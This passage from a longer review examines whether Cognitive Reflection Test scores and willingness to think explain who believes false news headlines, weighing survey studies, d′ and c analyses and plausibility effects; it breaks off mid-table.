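David and colleagues ask why millions of people play chess if thinking is unpleasant, and answer that people enjoy chess despite the effort. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue that people also value effort itself, and sometimes choose an activity because it is hard, as mountain climbers do. Shenhav had earlier helped to write the expected-value formula, in which effort only lowers the expected value. In the rule for checking headlines, C would be negative for a reader who enjoys the work of checking.

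Psychologists use the *Need for Cognition* scale to measure how much people enjoy thinking. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". In Westbrook and colleagues' experiment, people with a higher need for cognition gave up less money to avoid the harder levels, but the amount they gave up accounted for only 10 percent of the variation in need for cognition.

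Westbrook and colleagues' method assumed that everyone preferred the 1-back, the easiest level, so it couldn't identify anyone who preferred a harder one. Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, dropped this assumption and first asked participants which of two levels they would rather do for the same payment of one euro. Of 116 people, 71 valued the easiest level most, 40 valued a harder one most, and 5 had no clear favourite. Asked for the main reason behind their choices, 34.5 percent said they wanted to avoid effort and 22.4 percent said they wanted a challenge. However, participants knew that they would not receive the sums on offer, so they gave up no money by choosing a harder level.

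People who scored above the middle on the need for cognition scale found the harder levels less taxing and less unpleasant than other people did. Zerna and colleagues had predicted that they would also value the 2-back and 3-back more, but they didn't. A difference in value appeared only for the 4-back, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

People who seem to seek effort may have other reasons for their choices. In Kool and colleagues' first two experiments, a few people mostly chose the harder option. When the experimenters changed the look and position of the options several times during a session, nobody strongly preferred the harder one, so the earlier few had perhaps liked a particular colour or side. But in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants chose to put effort into sorting numbers even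 when it earned them nothing extra. Participants' reasons for such choices included finding the task interesting and not wanting to sit and wait with nothing to do.

People who avoid effort are not necessarily less able. In one 19-person experiment by Kool and colleagues, the people who slowed down most when switching between questions avoided switching most. But among the 800 or so people in *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, those with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more than others (a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A test of willingness to think therefore has to separate it from ability. The CRT is an awkward choice for this, because Frederick himself described it as a test of ability or willingness.

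### Ten cents

According to the cognitive miser account, people answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem because they avoid the effort of checking the first answer that comes to mind. But they may not have seen any reason to check it, and Frederick's respondents apparently hadn't.

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, tested whether people who get problems like the bat and ball wrong doubt their answers. They gave people one such problem and an easier one without a trap. In the easier one, for example, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so the obvious answer for the banana, 90 cents, is right. People who fell for the trap were less confident in their wrong answer than in their answer to the easy problem. They seem to have sensed that something was off, which is what we would expect of a miser who has a reason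 to look again and doesn't. But they were still fairly sure of their answer. The wording may also explain some of the drop in confidence, since "costs $1 more than" is harder to understand than "costs $2".

A correct answer doesn't show that someone thought hard, either. If people solve the problem by overcoming their first thought, they should rarely get it right at once. Bago and De Neys (2019) tested this in *The smart System 1* by having people answer twice. The first time, participants had to answer quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, as in Burič's study. They then answered again with as much time as they liked. Across seven studies, many of those who were right the second time had already been right the first time. Their correct answers came from intuition, which Raoelison and colleagues suspect is true of able reasoners in general. Most participants, however, were wrong both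 times.

People who were still wrong the second time, with no time limit, may not have used the extra time. In *The formation and revision of intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) tried various ways of prompting people to reflect, across 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly using the bat and ball problem. People often kept the wrong answer, and many stood by 10 cents even when they saw simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

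People can hold on to a wrong answer by checking it against the wrong problem. Suppose someone misreads the bat-and-ball puzzle and thinks that the bat costs $1.00, when it costs $1.00 more than the ball. She adds $0.10 for the ball, gets the stated total of $1.10, and is reassured. Stanovich would still call this miserly, because she checked only the easiest version of the problem. But telling her to think harder may only make her add the same numbers again.

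### Reflection or arithmetic

A person may also get the problem wrong because she is bad with numbers. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated reflection from numerical ability by looking at which wrong answers people gave. Someone who answers 10 cents has not got past the tempting answer, whereas someone who answers 20 cents has got past it but done the sum wrong.

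This gives two scores. The reflection score is the share of puzzles on which a person avoids the tempting answer, and the numerical ability score is the share of those puzzles that she gets right. Suppose she answers 5 cents for the ball, 20 minutes for the widgets and day 24 for the lily pads. Only day 24 is a tempting answer, so she scores 2/3 for reflection. Of her other two answers, only 5 cents is right, so she scores 1/2 for numerical ability.

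Sinayev and Peters examined whether people who do well on the CRT make better decisions because they reflect more or because they are better with numbers. The decisions included choices between smaller and larger sums of money paid at different times, and between safe and risky sums. In both studies, numerical ability explained why the CRT predicted good decisions, and reflection added nothing to the prediction.

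Pennycook and Ross (2016) replied in a commentary that the CRT also predicts things that involve no arithmetic, such as religious and paranormal beliefs, even after researchers adjust for cognitive ability, including numeracy. This is good evidence that the CRT measures more than arithmetic, but weaker evidence that it also measures willingness to think. Ability tests are imperfect, so some differences in ability remain after adjusting for their scores, and the CRT may pick these up.

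Another response is to write puzzles without arithmetic. The *CRT2*, a four-item test that Thomson and Oppenheimer published in 2016, includes a puzzle about Emily, whose father has three daughters. The first two are named April and May, and test-takers must name the third. The tempting answer is June, but the correct answer is Emily. Anyone who has heard the riddle before, however, can get it right without reflecting.

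In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) gave the CRT2 to adults in Britain and the United States and found that between 41 and 75 percent had seen each puzzle before. People who have seen such puzzles score higher. Researchers disagree about whether this matters, because in large studies the CRT still predicted other things after people had taken it repeatedly.

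Weatherhead and colleagues designed a test that has no right answers to remember. They described two situations to 473 people and asked them to write what they would do and why. In one, the participant has booked a restaurant for a birthday dinner and paid a deposit, and a friend forwards alarming customer reviews that contradict the professional critics. In the other, an online influencer warns against a drug that the participant's doctor has prescribed. Three language models sorted the replies by what people planned to do. Participants also completed the CRT2 and four new trick puzzles that fewer of them had seen.

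For each additional puzzle people solved, their odds of planning to phone the restaurant rose by 52 percent, and their odds of planning to consult official guidance or medical journals about the drug rose by 33 percent. Solving more puzzles made no detectable difference to their final decisions. CRT2 scores predicted neither the planned checks nor the decisions.

Phoning a restaurant takes some effort, so a plan to do it is closer to what we want to measure in readers than an answer to the puzzle about the price of a ball. But participants only wrote about checking. Those who solved more of the new puzzles also wrote longer replies, and longer replies named more sources, so higher puzzle scores may only reflect more effort on the survey.

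The two sets of puzzles didn't agree closely with each other, either. Their scores had a correlation of 0.36. Part of the problem is that four-item tests are noisy. Each had a reliability of about 0.5, where 1 would mean that its items ranked people perfectly consistently. The usual correction for this noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.364 / √(0.530 × 0.545) ≈ 0.68

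Even with the noise removed, the CRT2 and the new puzzles would overlap a good deal but would not measure quite the same thing. People who reported enjoying thinking did only slightly better on them, with correlations of 0.18 for the CRT2 and 0.11 for the new puzzles.

### Reading a CRT score

If a woman scores zero on the CRT and believes the headline about nurses' overtime, we can't conclude that she believed it because she avoids effort. She may have had no doubts about her test answers, checked them against the wrong problem, or found the algebra hard. A woman who scores three has shown that she can reach the right answers, but she may have done so by careful thought, good intuition, or remembering the puzzles.

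Scores are more informative when researchers compare many people. If low scorers believe more falsehoods than high scorers who match them in intelligence, numeracy and knowledge of the news, a difference in how they think probably plays some part, though the matching may have missed some differences in ability. The comparison also doesn't show whether low scorers would do better if they thought for longer, which often didn't help Meyer and Frederick's participants.

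Researchers could learn more from the same three puzzles by counting tempting wrong answers separately from other errors, as Sinayev and Peters did. Someone who answers 20 cents got past the first answer that came to mind, so her answer shouldn't count as evidence that people believe false news because they don't stop to think.

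## Surveys that link reflective thinking to spotting false news

If people believe false headlines because they stop at their first impression, those who give the tempting answers on the CRT should also be worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Pennycook and Rand tested this in 2017 on 3,446 Americans from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short tasks for pay.

### Two surveys in 2017

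In the January survey, 802 people saw 30 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, each with a picture, a byline and a source. The 15 false headlines came from the fact-checking website Snopes, and the 15 true ones came from mainstream outlets such as *The Washington Post*. A third of each set favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans and a third were not political. Beforehand, 195 other people had rated which party each political headline would favour if it were true. One false headline favouring Democrats was "Pennsylvania Federal Court Grants Legal Authority to REMOVE TRUMP After Russian Meddling", and one favouring Republicans was "Election Night: Hillary Was Drunk, Got Physical With Mook and Podesta".

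Participants said whether they had seen each story before, rated its accuracy on a four-point scale and said whether they would share it. They then took a seven-item CRT, with reworded versions of Frederick's three puzzles and the four puzzles from the CRT2, including the one about Emily and her sisters. Finally, they said whether they would prefer Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump as president if they had to choose, and Pennycook and Rand used the answer to divide them into two groups.

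Pennycook and Rand measured discernment as a person's average rating of true headlines minus their average rating of false ones, after putting both on a standard scale. Its correlation with the CRT score was 0.27. With a correlation of that size, if two participants are picked at random, the one with the higher CRT score will also have the better discernment about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.22, after they adjusted for age, gender, education and conservatism, and it was 0.24 when they left out headlines participants had seen before. The link was also similar when they counted tempting wrong answers on the CRT instead of right ones, so poor arithmetic, which leads to answers like 20 cents for the ball, probably doesn't explain it.

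The summer survey had 2,644 participants, drawn from the control groups of five experiments on fact-checking. Pennycook and Rand invited many of them because they had earlier described themselves as conservative, so the sample was fairly balanced politically, with 56 percent preferring Clinton. Participants rated 24 political headlines, half of them false. The correlation between CRT score and discernment was 0.22, or 0.19 after the same adjustments. Pennycook and Rand excluded 33 people who admitted looking up the headlines during the survey, so the result is about how well people judge headlines without searching.

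Pennycook and Rand also examined how reflective people judge false headlines that favor their own side. If people use deliberate thinking to defend their party, more reflective people should believe these headlines more, and the correlations in the first column below should be positive.

| Correlation of CRT score with rated accuracy | False, suits own side | False, suits other side | True, suits own side | True, suits other side |
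|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, January | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Trump supporters, January | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Clinton supporters, summer | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Trump supporters, summer | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

All four are negative, although the −0.08 for Trump supporters in January is too small to distinguish from zero. Reflective people rated true headlines about as accurate as other people did, or slightly more so, which means they didn't simply distrust all news. Most of their advantage came from giving lower ratings to false headlines, and a further analysis by Pennycook and Rand showed that most of those headlines were implausible.

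In each survey, participants overall were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their own side. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations in January and 0.18 in the summer. (This measure is Cohen's *d*. Like d′, it is a distance between two averages in standard deviations, but here the averages are of people's discernment for the two kinds of headline.) Pennycook and Rand took the difference as evidence against motivated reasoning, since a partisan who believed any flattering story should struggle to tell the true ones from the false.

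But discernment doesn't measure the kind of bias Cora had in the earlier example. She told true headlines from false ones equally well whichever side they favoured, but she still believed more of the false headlines that suited her own side. Pennycook and Rand's participants also tended to rate false headlines as more accurate when they suited their side. Pennycook and Rand suggest that the two sides may start with different beliefs about what is plausible. People may also know more about news that favours their party, which would help them tell true from false in that news without extra thought.

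### What Pennycook and Rand concede

Pennycook and Rand call their effects modest. The correlations between CRT scores and discernment ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 across groups and kinds of headline. In research on differences between people, 0.10 counts as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large, so these results are ordinary for the field. Still, at a correlation of 0.27, CRT scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in discernment.

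Pennycook and Rand also point out that their Mechanical Turk workers don't represent the American public, although they argue that frequent internet users are the people most likely to come across false news. Unlike in a real feed, participants saw one news story after another, with as many from the other political side as from their own. They cite a study of Facebook in which stories from the other side made up only 24 percent of the news in liberals' feeds and 35 percent in conservatives'.

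The survey also differed from ordinary reading by asking people whether each headline was accurate. Dan Kahan, whose theory Pennycook and Rand were testing, suggested to them that this question might make people more analytical and objective than usual. If he is right, people are more careless and more partisan when reading their feeds than when answering these surveys, but we can't tell from the surveys which of the two changes more.

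Pennycook and Rand also concede that the CRT partly measures numeracy, and that future work must determine whether willingness to think is itself associated with discernment. Yet they conclude that people fall for fake news "because they fail to think". Their data support the weaker claim that people who do well on trick puzzles are somewhat better at telling true headlines from false ones, including headlines that suit their own side.

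### Other countries and larger samples

That weaker claim has held up well. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, recruited social media users in countries including Argentina, China, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. To measure belief, they had 8,527 of them each rate the accuracy of 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19, from a common set of 45. In every country, people with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, people who scored one standard deviation above the CRT average were about 3.4 points better at this than average scorers of the same age, sex, education and social status.

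Belief in the false headlines varied much more between countries than belief in the true ones. People in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as people in the United Kingdom did. The same false claim can therefore be plausible in one country and not in another. Arechar and colleagues' samples matched each country's population on age and sex but not on education, and in some countries participants were more educated than the public.

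Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023), in *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, repeated the January survey with Hungarian headlines and a better sample of 991 people, who represented Hungarian adults who use the internet at least once a week. The correlation between CRT score and discernment was again 0.27, but the correlations for party preference (0.26), education (0.24) and skill with digital media (0.21) were about as strong.

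The overall figure does not show that results differed between supporters and opponents of Viktor Orbán's government. Among opposition voters, more reflective people gave lower ratings to false headlines of every kind. Among government voters, CRT scores had almost no relationship with belief in false political headlines, whether these favoured Orbán (−0.02) or not (−0.01). But more reflective government voters did give lower ratings to false headlines unrelated to politics (−0.18).

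Reflection seems to have helped government voters with other subjects but not with politics. They don't seem to have used it to defend their side either, since the more reflective among them should then have believed the pro-Orbán headlines more. One possible explanation is that they lacked the relevant knowledge. According to Faragó and colleagues, pro-government outlets in Hungary run systematic disinformation campaigns. A reader who gets most of her news from those outlets may remember nothing that contradicts a false story, however hard she thinks.

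The largest body of evidence is American. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, collected 256,337 raw answers from 11,561 people in 31 experiments, in which people judged true and false headlines one at a time. If an experiment had tested a remedy for misinformation, they used only the people who hadn't received it. They fitted a single statistical model to all the answers, which let them estimate truth sensitivity separately from the general tendency to call headlines true or false. Many earlier researchers had reported only how accurate people were.

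The average d′ was 1.19, and people judged about two thirds of both the true and the false headlines correctly. Sultan and colleagues measured analytical thinking with the CRT and found that it was strongly linked to truth sensitivity (β = 0.66, comparing people two standard deviations apart). A reader one standard deviation above the CRT average would therefore have a d′ of about 1.52, and a reader one standard deviation below it would have about 0.86. Reflective people were also slightly stricter about calling headlines true. With these estimates, the formulas for d′ and c give the following figures for a typical headline and two otherwise average readers.

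| Reader | d′ | c | True headlines believed | False headlines believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reflective | 1.52 | 0.13 | 74% | 19% |
| Less reflective | 0.86 | −0.07 | 69% | 36% |

The more reflective reader believes about half as many false headlines as the less reflective reader, partly because she is harder to convince. If she were as easy to convince, she would believe 24 percent of them rather than 19 percent. A researcher who counted only false beliefs would attribute the whole difference to better judgment.

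Education had little estimated effect on d′ (0.07, with a likely range of 0.00 to 0.13). The model adjusts for CRT scores, so any benefit of schooling that comes from making people more reflective would count towards the CRT's effect. Pennycook and Rand also found only a small link with education after adjusting for CRT scores, but Faragó and colleagues found a clearer one in Hungary, slightly larger than the link with the CRT.

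Knowledge may still matter despite the American result. Sultan and colleagues sorted people into only three levels of schooling, and a degree in chemistry, for example, doesn't teach political facts such as the Senate's calendar. Older people had higher truth sensitivity than younger ones (β = 0.38), and Sultan and colleagues suggest accumulated knowledge as one possible reason. They also warn that older people who take online surveys may be unusually comfortable using the internet.

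Participants from Mechanical Turk also had a d′ about 0.60 higher than those from Lucid, another platform that supplies survey participants. Sultan and colleagues think people on one platform may take the task more seriously, while those on the other may click through quickly. Eight of the 31 experiments hadn't included the CRT, so Sultan and colleagues filled in the average score for those participants.

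### Sensitivity and strictness

The 274 participants in Hubeny and colleagues' study of political headlines, the source of the earlier worked example of d′ and c, answered only "true" or "false". They also completed a seven-item CRT like the one Pennycook and Rand used, along with 14 other measures of personality and thinking.

CRT score had a correlation of 0.30 with truth sensitivity and a negligible 0.02 with acceptance threshold. Reflective people were better at telling true from false but no harder to convince. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* found a similar pattern in Chile, where 634 people, nearly all students, judged headlines about COVID-19. Those with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but CRT score had little to do with general readiness to say "true".

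Hubeny and colleagues then asked what determined how many false headlines a person believed, using d′, c and partisan bias together as predictors. The formulas for d′ and c include the share of false headlines that a person believes, so scores calculated from the same headlines would predict it automatically. They therefore calculated the scores from the odd-numbered headlines and used them to predict answers to the even-numbered ones, and then did the reverse. They did this separately for false headlines that suited the participant's side and those that suited the other side, which made four tests.

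In all four, people's threshold (how readily they believed headlines in general) was a stronger predictor of how many political falsehoods they believed than their truth sensitivity (how well they told true from false). The coefficients ran from −0.49 to −0.67 for the threshold and from −0.14 to −0.32 for truth sensitivity. They are negative because stricter people and more discerning people both believe fewer false headlines. CRT scores did not predict the threshold.

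In a second study, 222 people, most of them British, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. This time, truth sensitivity was the stronger predictor in three of the four tests, but the CRT correlations hardly changed, at 0.32 with truth sensitivity and −0.01 with the threshold.

The formulas suggest why the two studies differ. Rearranging the definitions of d′ and c gives

z(FA) = −c − d′/2

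where FA is the share of false headlines a person believes. Whichever term varies more from person to person will do more to explain who believes falsehoods. In the politics study, the standard deviation of c was 0.50 and that of d′/2 was about 0.25, so people differed twice as much in strictness as in the part that depends on sensitivity. In the vaccine study, the standard deviations were 0.24 and about 0.35. Perhaps people vary a lot in how far they trust political news, and vary more in what they know about vaccines. Measurement may also have played a part, because the politics study measured the threshold more reliably than truth sensitivity, while in the vaccine study it was the other way round.

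Partisan bias also helped to predict false beliefs in every test, but it had no reliable relationship with CRT scores. The correlation was 0.11 in the politics study and −0.12 in the vaccine study, neither distinguishable from zero. However, Sultan and colleagues, with far more data, found that partisan bias was slightly stronger among reflective people.

### What is left for laziness to explain

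In the earlier example, the CRT helps to predict the errors of only one reader, Ann, who barely tells true from false. Ben believes false headlines because he more readily believes headlines of any kind, and Cora believes more of those that suit her party. In Hubeny and colleagues' data, performance on the bat-and-ball problem hardly predicts either habit.

Even for people like Ann, the CRT predicts only part of the difference. Both the CRT and d′ are noisy measures, which makes the correlation between them look smaller than it is. The correction used earlier for the CRT2 raises Hubeny and colleagues' correlations from 0.30 and 0.32 to about 0.4 in both studies. At that size, reflection would account for roughly a sixth of the differences between people in truth sensitivity. The uncorrected CRT score accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in how many false political headlines people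 believed, and about 7 percent for vaccine headlines.

These small percentages don't refute the cognitive miser account, because they concern why some people do worse than others, and the account is also meant to explain why people in general make mistakes. If everyone skimmed headlines equally carelessly, no measure of thoughtfulness could predict who believed more falsehoods, but everyone might still do better by slowing down. The surveys could therefore miss most of the harm done by avoiding mental effort if people differ only a little in how they read headlines, even if they differ a lot on puzzles.

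The surveys could instead exaggerate the harm of avoiding mental effort, because people who do well on the CRT might judge headlines better for reasons unrelated to effort.

### Effort, ability and knowledge

These surveys all measured reflection and belief at about the same time, so they can't show which came first. Reflective people may judge headlines better because they think about them more. But reading reliable news for years may also make people more reflective, because they often come across claims that clash with what they know. Or growing up in a family that argued about facts may teach people both to question their first thoughts and to follow the news.

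The correlation could also arise because some people take the survey more seriously than others. Arechar and colleagues included attention checks, questions that catch people who aren't reading properly. People who passed more of them were better at telling true headlines from false ones in all 16 countries, and the link was about as strong as the one with the CRT. Someone who hurries through a survey to get paid will tend to miss the trick in the CRT puzzles and rate the headlines carelessly. That person is avoiding effort in the survey, but may pay more attention to a headline about their own job.

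Ability is harder to separate from effort. In *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, Lemaire, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave 432 adolescents aged 11 to 14 and 132 young adults puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and puzzles without one. Anyone who merely struggles with arithmetic should do badly on both. After adjustment for age, the correlation with discernment was 0.23 for the puzzles with a trap and 0.10 for those without. That suggests that resisting the tempting answer matters more than arithmetic. However, puzzles without a trap are usually easy, and if nearly everyone solves them, they are a poor measure of differences in ability.

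Another approach is to ask people how much they like thinking, a trait called need for cognition. If willingness to think explains how well people judge headlines, those who score high on this trait should do better than others of equal ability. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* reports that some studies that take general cognitive ability into account find only limited or inconsistent links of this kind. Arechar and colleagues found that people who said they preferred analytic thinking had better discernment in every country they studied, but they adjusted for education, not ability.

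*Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* reports a national survey in which people with a high need for cognition were better at identifying false news. So were people with a high need for closure, who want firm answers and dislike open questions. On the cognitive miser account, we might expect these people to settle for their first impression and do worse. But the result concerns only false items, so they may have been more inclined to call any item false.

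None of these surveys measured whether people had the facts they needed to judge each headline. Pennycook and Rand checked their result on headlines that participants hadn't seen before, but this excludes only knowledge of those particular stories. Someone may never have seen the headline about nurses' overtime and still know about the August recess. Lemaire and colleagues found that discernment improved steadily from the age of 11, when children couldn't reliably tell true headlines from false ones, to adulthood. Performance on the trap puzzles accounted for 29 percent of this improvement. The study can't rule out that general knowledge contributed, since children and adults saw the same headlines.

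Existing beliefs also matter. In Hubeny and colleagues' vaccine study, the best predictor of truth sensitivity was conspiracy mentality, the tendency to explain events by secret plots (r = −0.48, compared with 0.32 for the CRT). Stanovich would call such beliefs harmful mindware, because a reader who checks a false story against them may find that it fits. Hubeny and colleagues also found that the CRT, conspiracy mentality, openness to contrary evidence and a weakness for profound-sounding nonsense largely reflect a single underlying trait, which they call *reflective open-mindedness*. This trait predicted truth sensitivity in both studies, but whatever else the CRT measures did not do so consistently.

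According to *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, mental capacity, willingness to deliberate and mindware are "unavoidably intertwined". A person who finds thinking easy will probably do more of it and learn more as a result, which makes the next problem easier still. This complicates the usual adjustment for ability and knowledge. Adjusting for them may also remove some of the effect of willingness, but without the adjustment, researchers may attribute effects of ability and knowledge to willingness.

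## Studies that compare plausible and implausible falsehoods

Many of the false headlines in the surveys were far-fetched, like the one about Hillary Clinton being drunk on election night. Avoiding mental effort might explain why people believe such headlines but not why they believe ones that sound true, like the one about nurses' overtime. In the third study of their 2019 paper, Pennycook and Rand examined whether the link between reflection and belief depends on how plausible a headline is.

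### Forty-four headlines

They pooled the 22 false and 22 true political headlines from their two surveys. For each headline, they calculated the correlation between CRT scores and accuracy ratings among the Clinton supporters who had judged it, and did the same for Trump supporters, which gave them 88 correlations. A negative correlation means that more reflective people believed the headline less.

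Pennycook and Rand measured plausibility by having people rate how likely each headline was to be true, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The raters were the same 195 people who had rated which party each headline would favour. The researchers averaged the plausibility ratings separately for Clinton supporters and Trump supporters, since the two groups may disagree about how plausible a story is.

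People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were less likely than others to believe headlines rated below the middle of the plausibility scale, and more likely to believe those rated above it. The correlation between CRT score and belief in a headline tended to rise with the headline's plausibility (r = 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters). Plausibility accounted for about two thirds of the variation between headlines in that correlation. This figure doesn't measure how much reflection explains people's beliefs, and the correlation between CRT score and belief in any one headline may still be weak.

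The CRT correlation did not detectably depend on which party a headline favoured, though it should have if reflective people used their reasoning to defend their party. The correlation between a headline's partisan lean and its CRT correlation was about 0.17 in size for either group, too weak to distinguish from zero.

Pennycook and Rand checked the result with a second analysis, which used each person's rating of each headline. From their estimates for the two ends of the plausibility scale, we can work out how the effect of reflection changes in between:

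Clinton supporters: effect of reflection = −0.622 + 1.164 × P

Trump supporters: effect of reflection = −0.577 + 1.125 × P

Here P is plausibility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a positive effect means that reflective people rate a headline as more accurate than other people do. The effect is zero at P = 0.53 for Clinton supporters and P = 0.51 for Trump supporters. For both groups, it is about −0.3 at P = 0.25 and about +0.25 at P = 0.75.

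In this analysis, the effect of reflection among Trump supporters varied with a headline's partisan slant, from −0.214 for the most pro-Democratic headlines to 0.060 for the most pro-Republican. This change was statistically significant and in the direction the rival account predicts, but it was only a quarter as large as the change for plausibility.

The formulas have no term for whether a headline is true. Taken literally, they predict that reflective people will believe a sufficiently plausible falsehood more than other people do.

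### Plausibility as a cue

Pennycook and Rand suggest that reflective people are better at using implausibility as a sign that a headline is inaccurate. A reflective reader judges a story by whether it fits what she knows, while a hasty reader may hardly notice how likely it sounds. If the reflective reader considers the story about Clinton hitting two of her campaign staff, it will probably seem less likely to her. But if she considers the story about nurses' overtime and doesn't remember the August recess, she may recall other disputes over public spending and become more convinced.

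A reader can therefore look discerning without knowing anything about the particular stories. Suppose two readers can judge whether a headline is true only by its plausibility. The hasty one believes 60 percent of plausible headlines and 40 percent of implausible ones. The reflective one pays more attention to plausibility and believes 75 percent and 15 percent. The table shows how each would do on three invented sets of 20 true and 20 false headlines.

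| Plausible headlines in the set | Hasty reader believes | Reflective reader believes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of the 20 true, 2 of the 20 false | 56% of true, 42% of false | 63% of true, 21% of false |
| 10 of the 20 true, 10 of the 20 false | 50% of true, 50% of false | 45% of true, 45% of false |
| 8 of the 20 true, 14 of the 20 false | 48% of true, 54% of false | 39% of true, 57% of false |

In the top row, the reflective reader's discernment is 42 percentage points and the hasty reader's is 14. When true and false headlines are equally plausible, neither reader has any discernment. In the bottom row, where the falsehoods are more plausible than the truths, the reflective reader does worse than the hasty one. In every row, the reflective reader is more likely to believe a plausible falsehood (75 percent versus 60 percent).

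The example is exaggerated, because real readers sometimes know something about the story itself. But it shows that the link the surveys found between CRT scores and discernment could come partly from the choice of headlines. If most of the false headlines are implausible, as in the top row, attention to plausibility is enough to produce the link.

Pennycook and Rand say in a footnote that reflective people don't rely on plausibility in general. They contrast headlines with logic problems, in which the task is to say whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, although the conclusion is false. Less reflective people tend to reject such arguments because the conclusion sounds wrong, while people with high CRT scores are better at judging only the logic. Pennycook and Rand therefore argue that reflective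 people use plausibility for headlines because plausible headlines usually are true, at least in their materials.

Reflective people use plausibility when it helps and ignore it when it misleads. But a person solving the penguin problem knows that plausibility is irrelevant. She also has all the information she needs, as she would in the bat-and-ball problem. A person reading a plausible false headline is not told that plausibility is a poor guide, and has to remember the missing fact or look it up.

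Pennycook and Rand make a similar point about climate change, where some studies have found that better reasoners are more polarised. They suggest that even the most reflective members of the public lack the training to judge climate science, so thinking harder doesn't lead them to any particular conclusion. The same may be true of plausible falsehoods.

Whether a careful reader should trust plausibility depends on what she reads, as in Stanovich's distinction between benign and hostile environments. In the top row of the table, 16 of the 18 plausible headlines are true, compared with only 8 of 22 in the bottom row. A person who relies on plausibility reasons equally carefully in both cases, but it helps her only in the first.

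### Why Study 3 cannot settle the question

Plausible false headlines would test this argument, but Pennycook and Rand had few of them. Most of their plausible headlines were true and most of their implausible ones were false. The CRT correlations were negative for nearly all the false headlines and positive for a large majority of the true ones, so they show much the same pattern whether the headlines are sorted by truth or by plausibility.

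The results therefore also fit a different explanation, in which reflective people remember more of the relevant facts and so get closer to the truth. Both explanations predict that reflective people will believe plausible truths more and implausible falsehoods less. If reflective people go by plausibility, they should also believe plausible falsehoods more and true headlines that sound unlikely less. If they get closer to the truth, the opposite should happen in both cases.

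Pennycook and Rand's plausible headlines provide little evidence even about the effect of plausibility itself. Of the 88 correlations, 54 came from headlines below the middle of the plausibility scale and 34 from headlines above it. Plausibility was strongly linked to the CRT correlation among the 54 (r = 0.65). Among the 34, the link was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.30, p = 0.086), and its true value could be anything from about zero to nearly 0.6. Pennycook and Rand attribute the weaker result to the small number of items and the lack of highly plausible ones. Looking at only part of the scale also tends to shrink a correlation. So we can't tell whether reflective people's belief keeps rising as headlines become more plausible, or levels off.

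Careless answering could also produce part of the overall pattern. Someone who clicks at random on a four-point accuracy scale will average about 2.5 whether the headlines are plausible or not. People who read the headlines will give lower ratings to those that sound false and higher ratings to those that sound true. If these careful people also do better on the CRT, higher scores will correlate with less belief in implausible headlines and more belief in plausible ones, even if reflection has no effect.

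Pennycook and Rand partly guarded against this. They excluded 51 people from the summer survey who admitted answering at random. Their check on tempting wrong answers in the January survey also helps, since a person answering at random would rarely give those. But these measures may miss people who were only somewhat careless.

Pennycook and Rand thought of Study 3 only after finishing the two surveys, so they hadn't chosen the headlines with that study in mind. A better test would use true and false headlines that readers find equally plausible, and check whether reflective people still tell them apart.

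### Headlines that slant real events

One way to find harder material is to use stories that are misleading but not invented. *Beyond “fake news”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) used *hyperpartisan* headlines, which report real events in a biased or misleading way. One was about Trump saying "Stupid Things On Fox" and prosecutors using them against him in court within two hours. Trump had said on television that his former lawyer had represented him over Stormy Daniels, who said she had had an affair with him. The headline calls his remarks stupid without reporting what they were.

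Ross and colleagues also wanted material that was harder to judge, but for a different reason from ours. They thought that blatant fake news might leave people too little "intellectual wiggle room" to defend their party, in which case earlier surveys would have missed motivated reasoning.

In June 2018, Ross and colleagues recruited 996 Americans from Mechanical Turk and 977 from Lucid, whose sample matched the country on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Participants saw 10 false, 10 hyperpartisan and 10 true headlines, half favouring each party. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to say whether each headline described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way", and the others to say whether they would share it. Separating the two questions matters because asking people about accuracy first makes them less willing to share false headlines.

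The table shows how CRT scores correlated with judging headlines accurate and unbiased. Ross and colleagues counted people who preferred Clinton as Democrats and those who preferred Trump as Republicans.

| Participants | False, suits own side | Slanted, suits own side | Slanted, suits other side | True, suits own side | True, suits other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, Mechanical Turk | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
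| Republicans, Mechanical Turk | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.32 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| Democrats, Lucid | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
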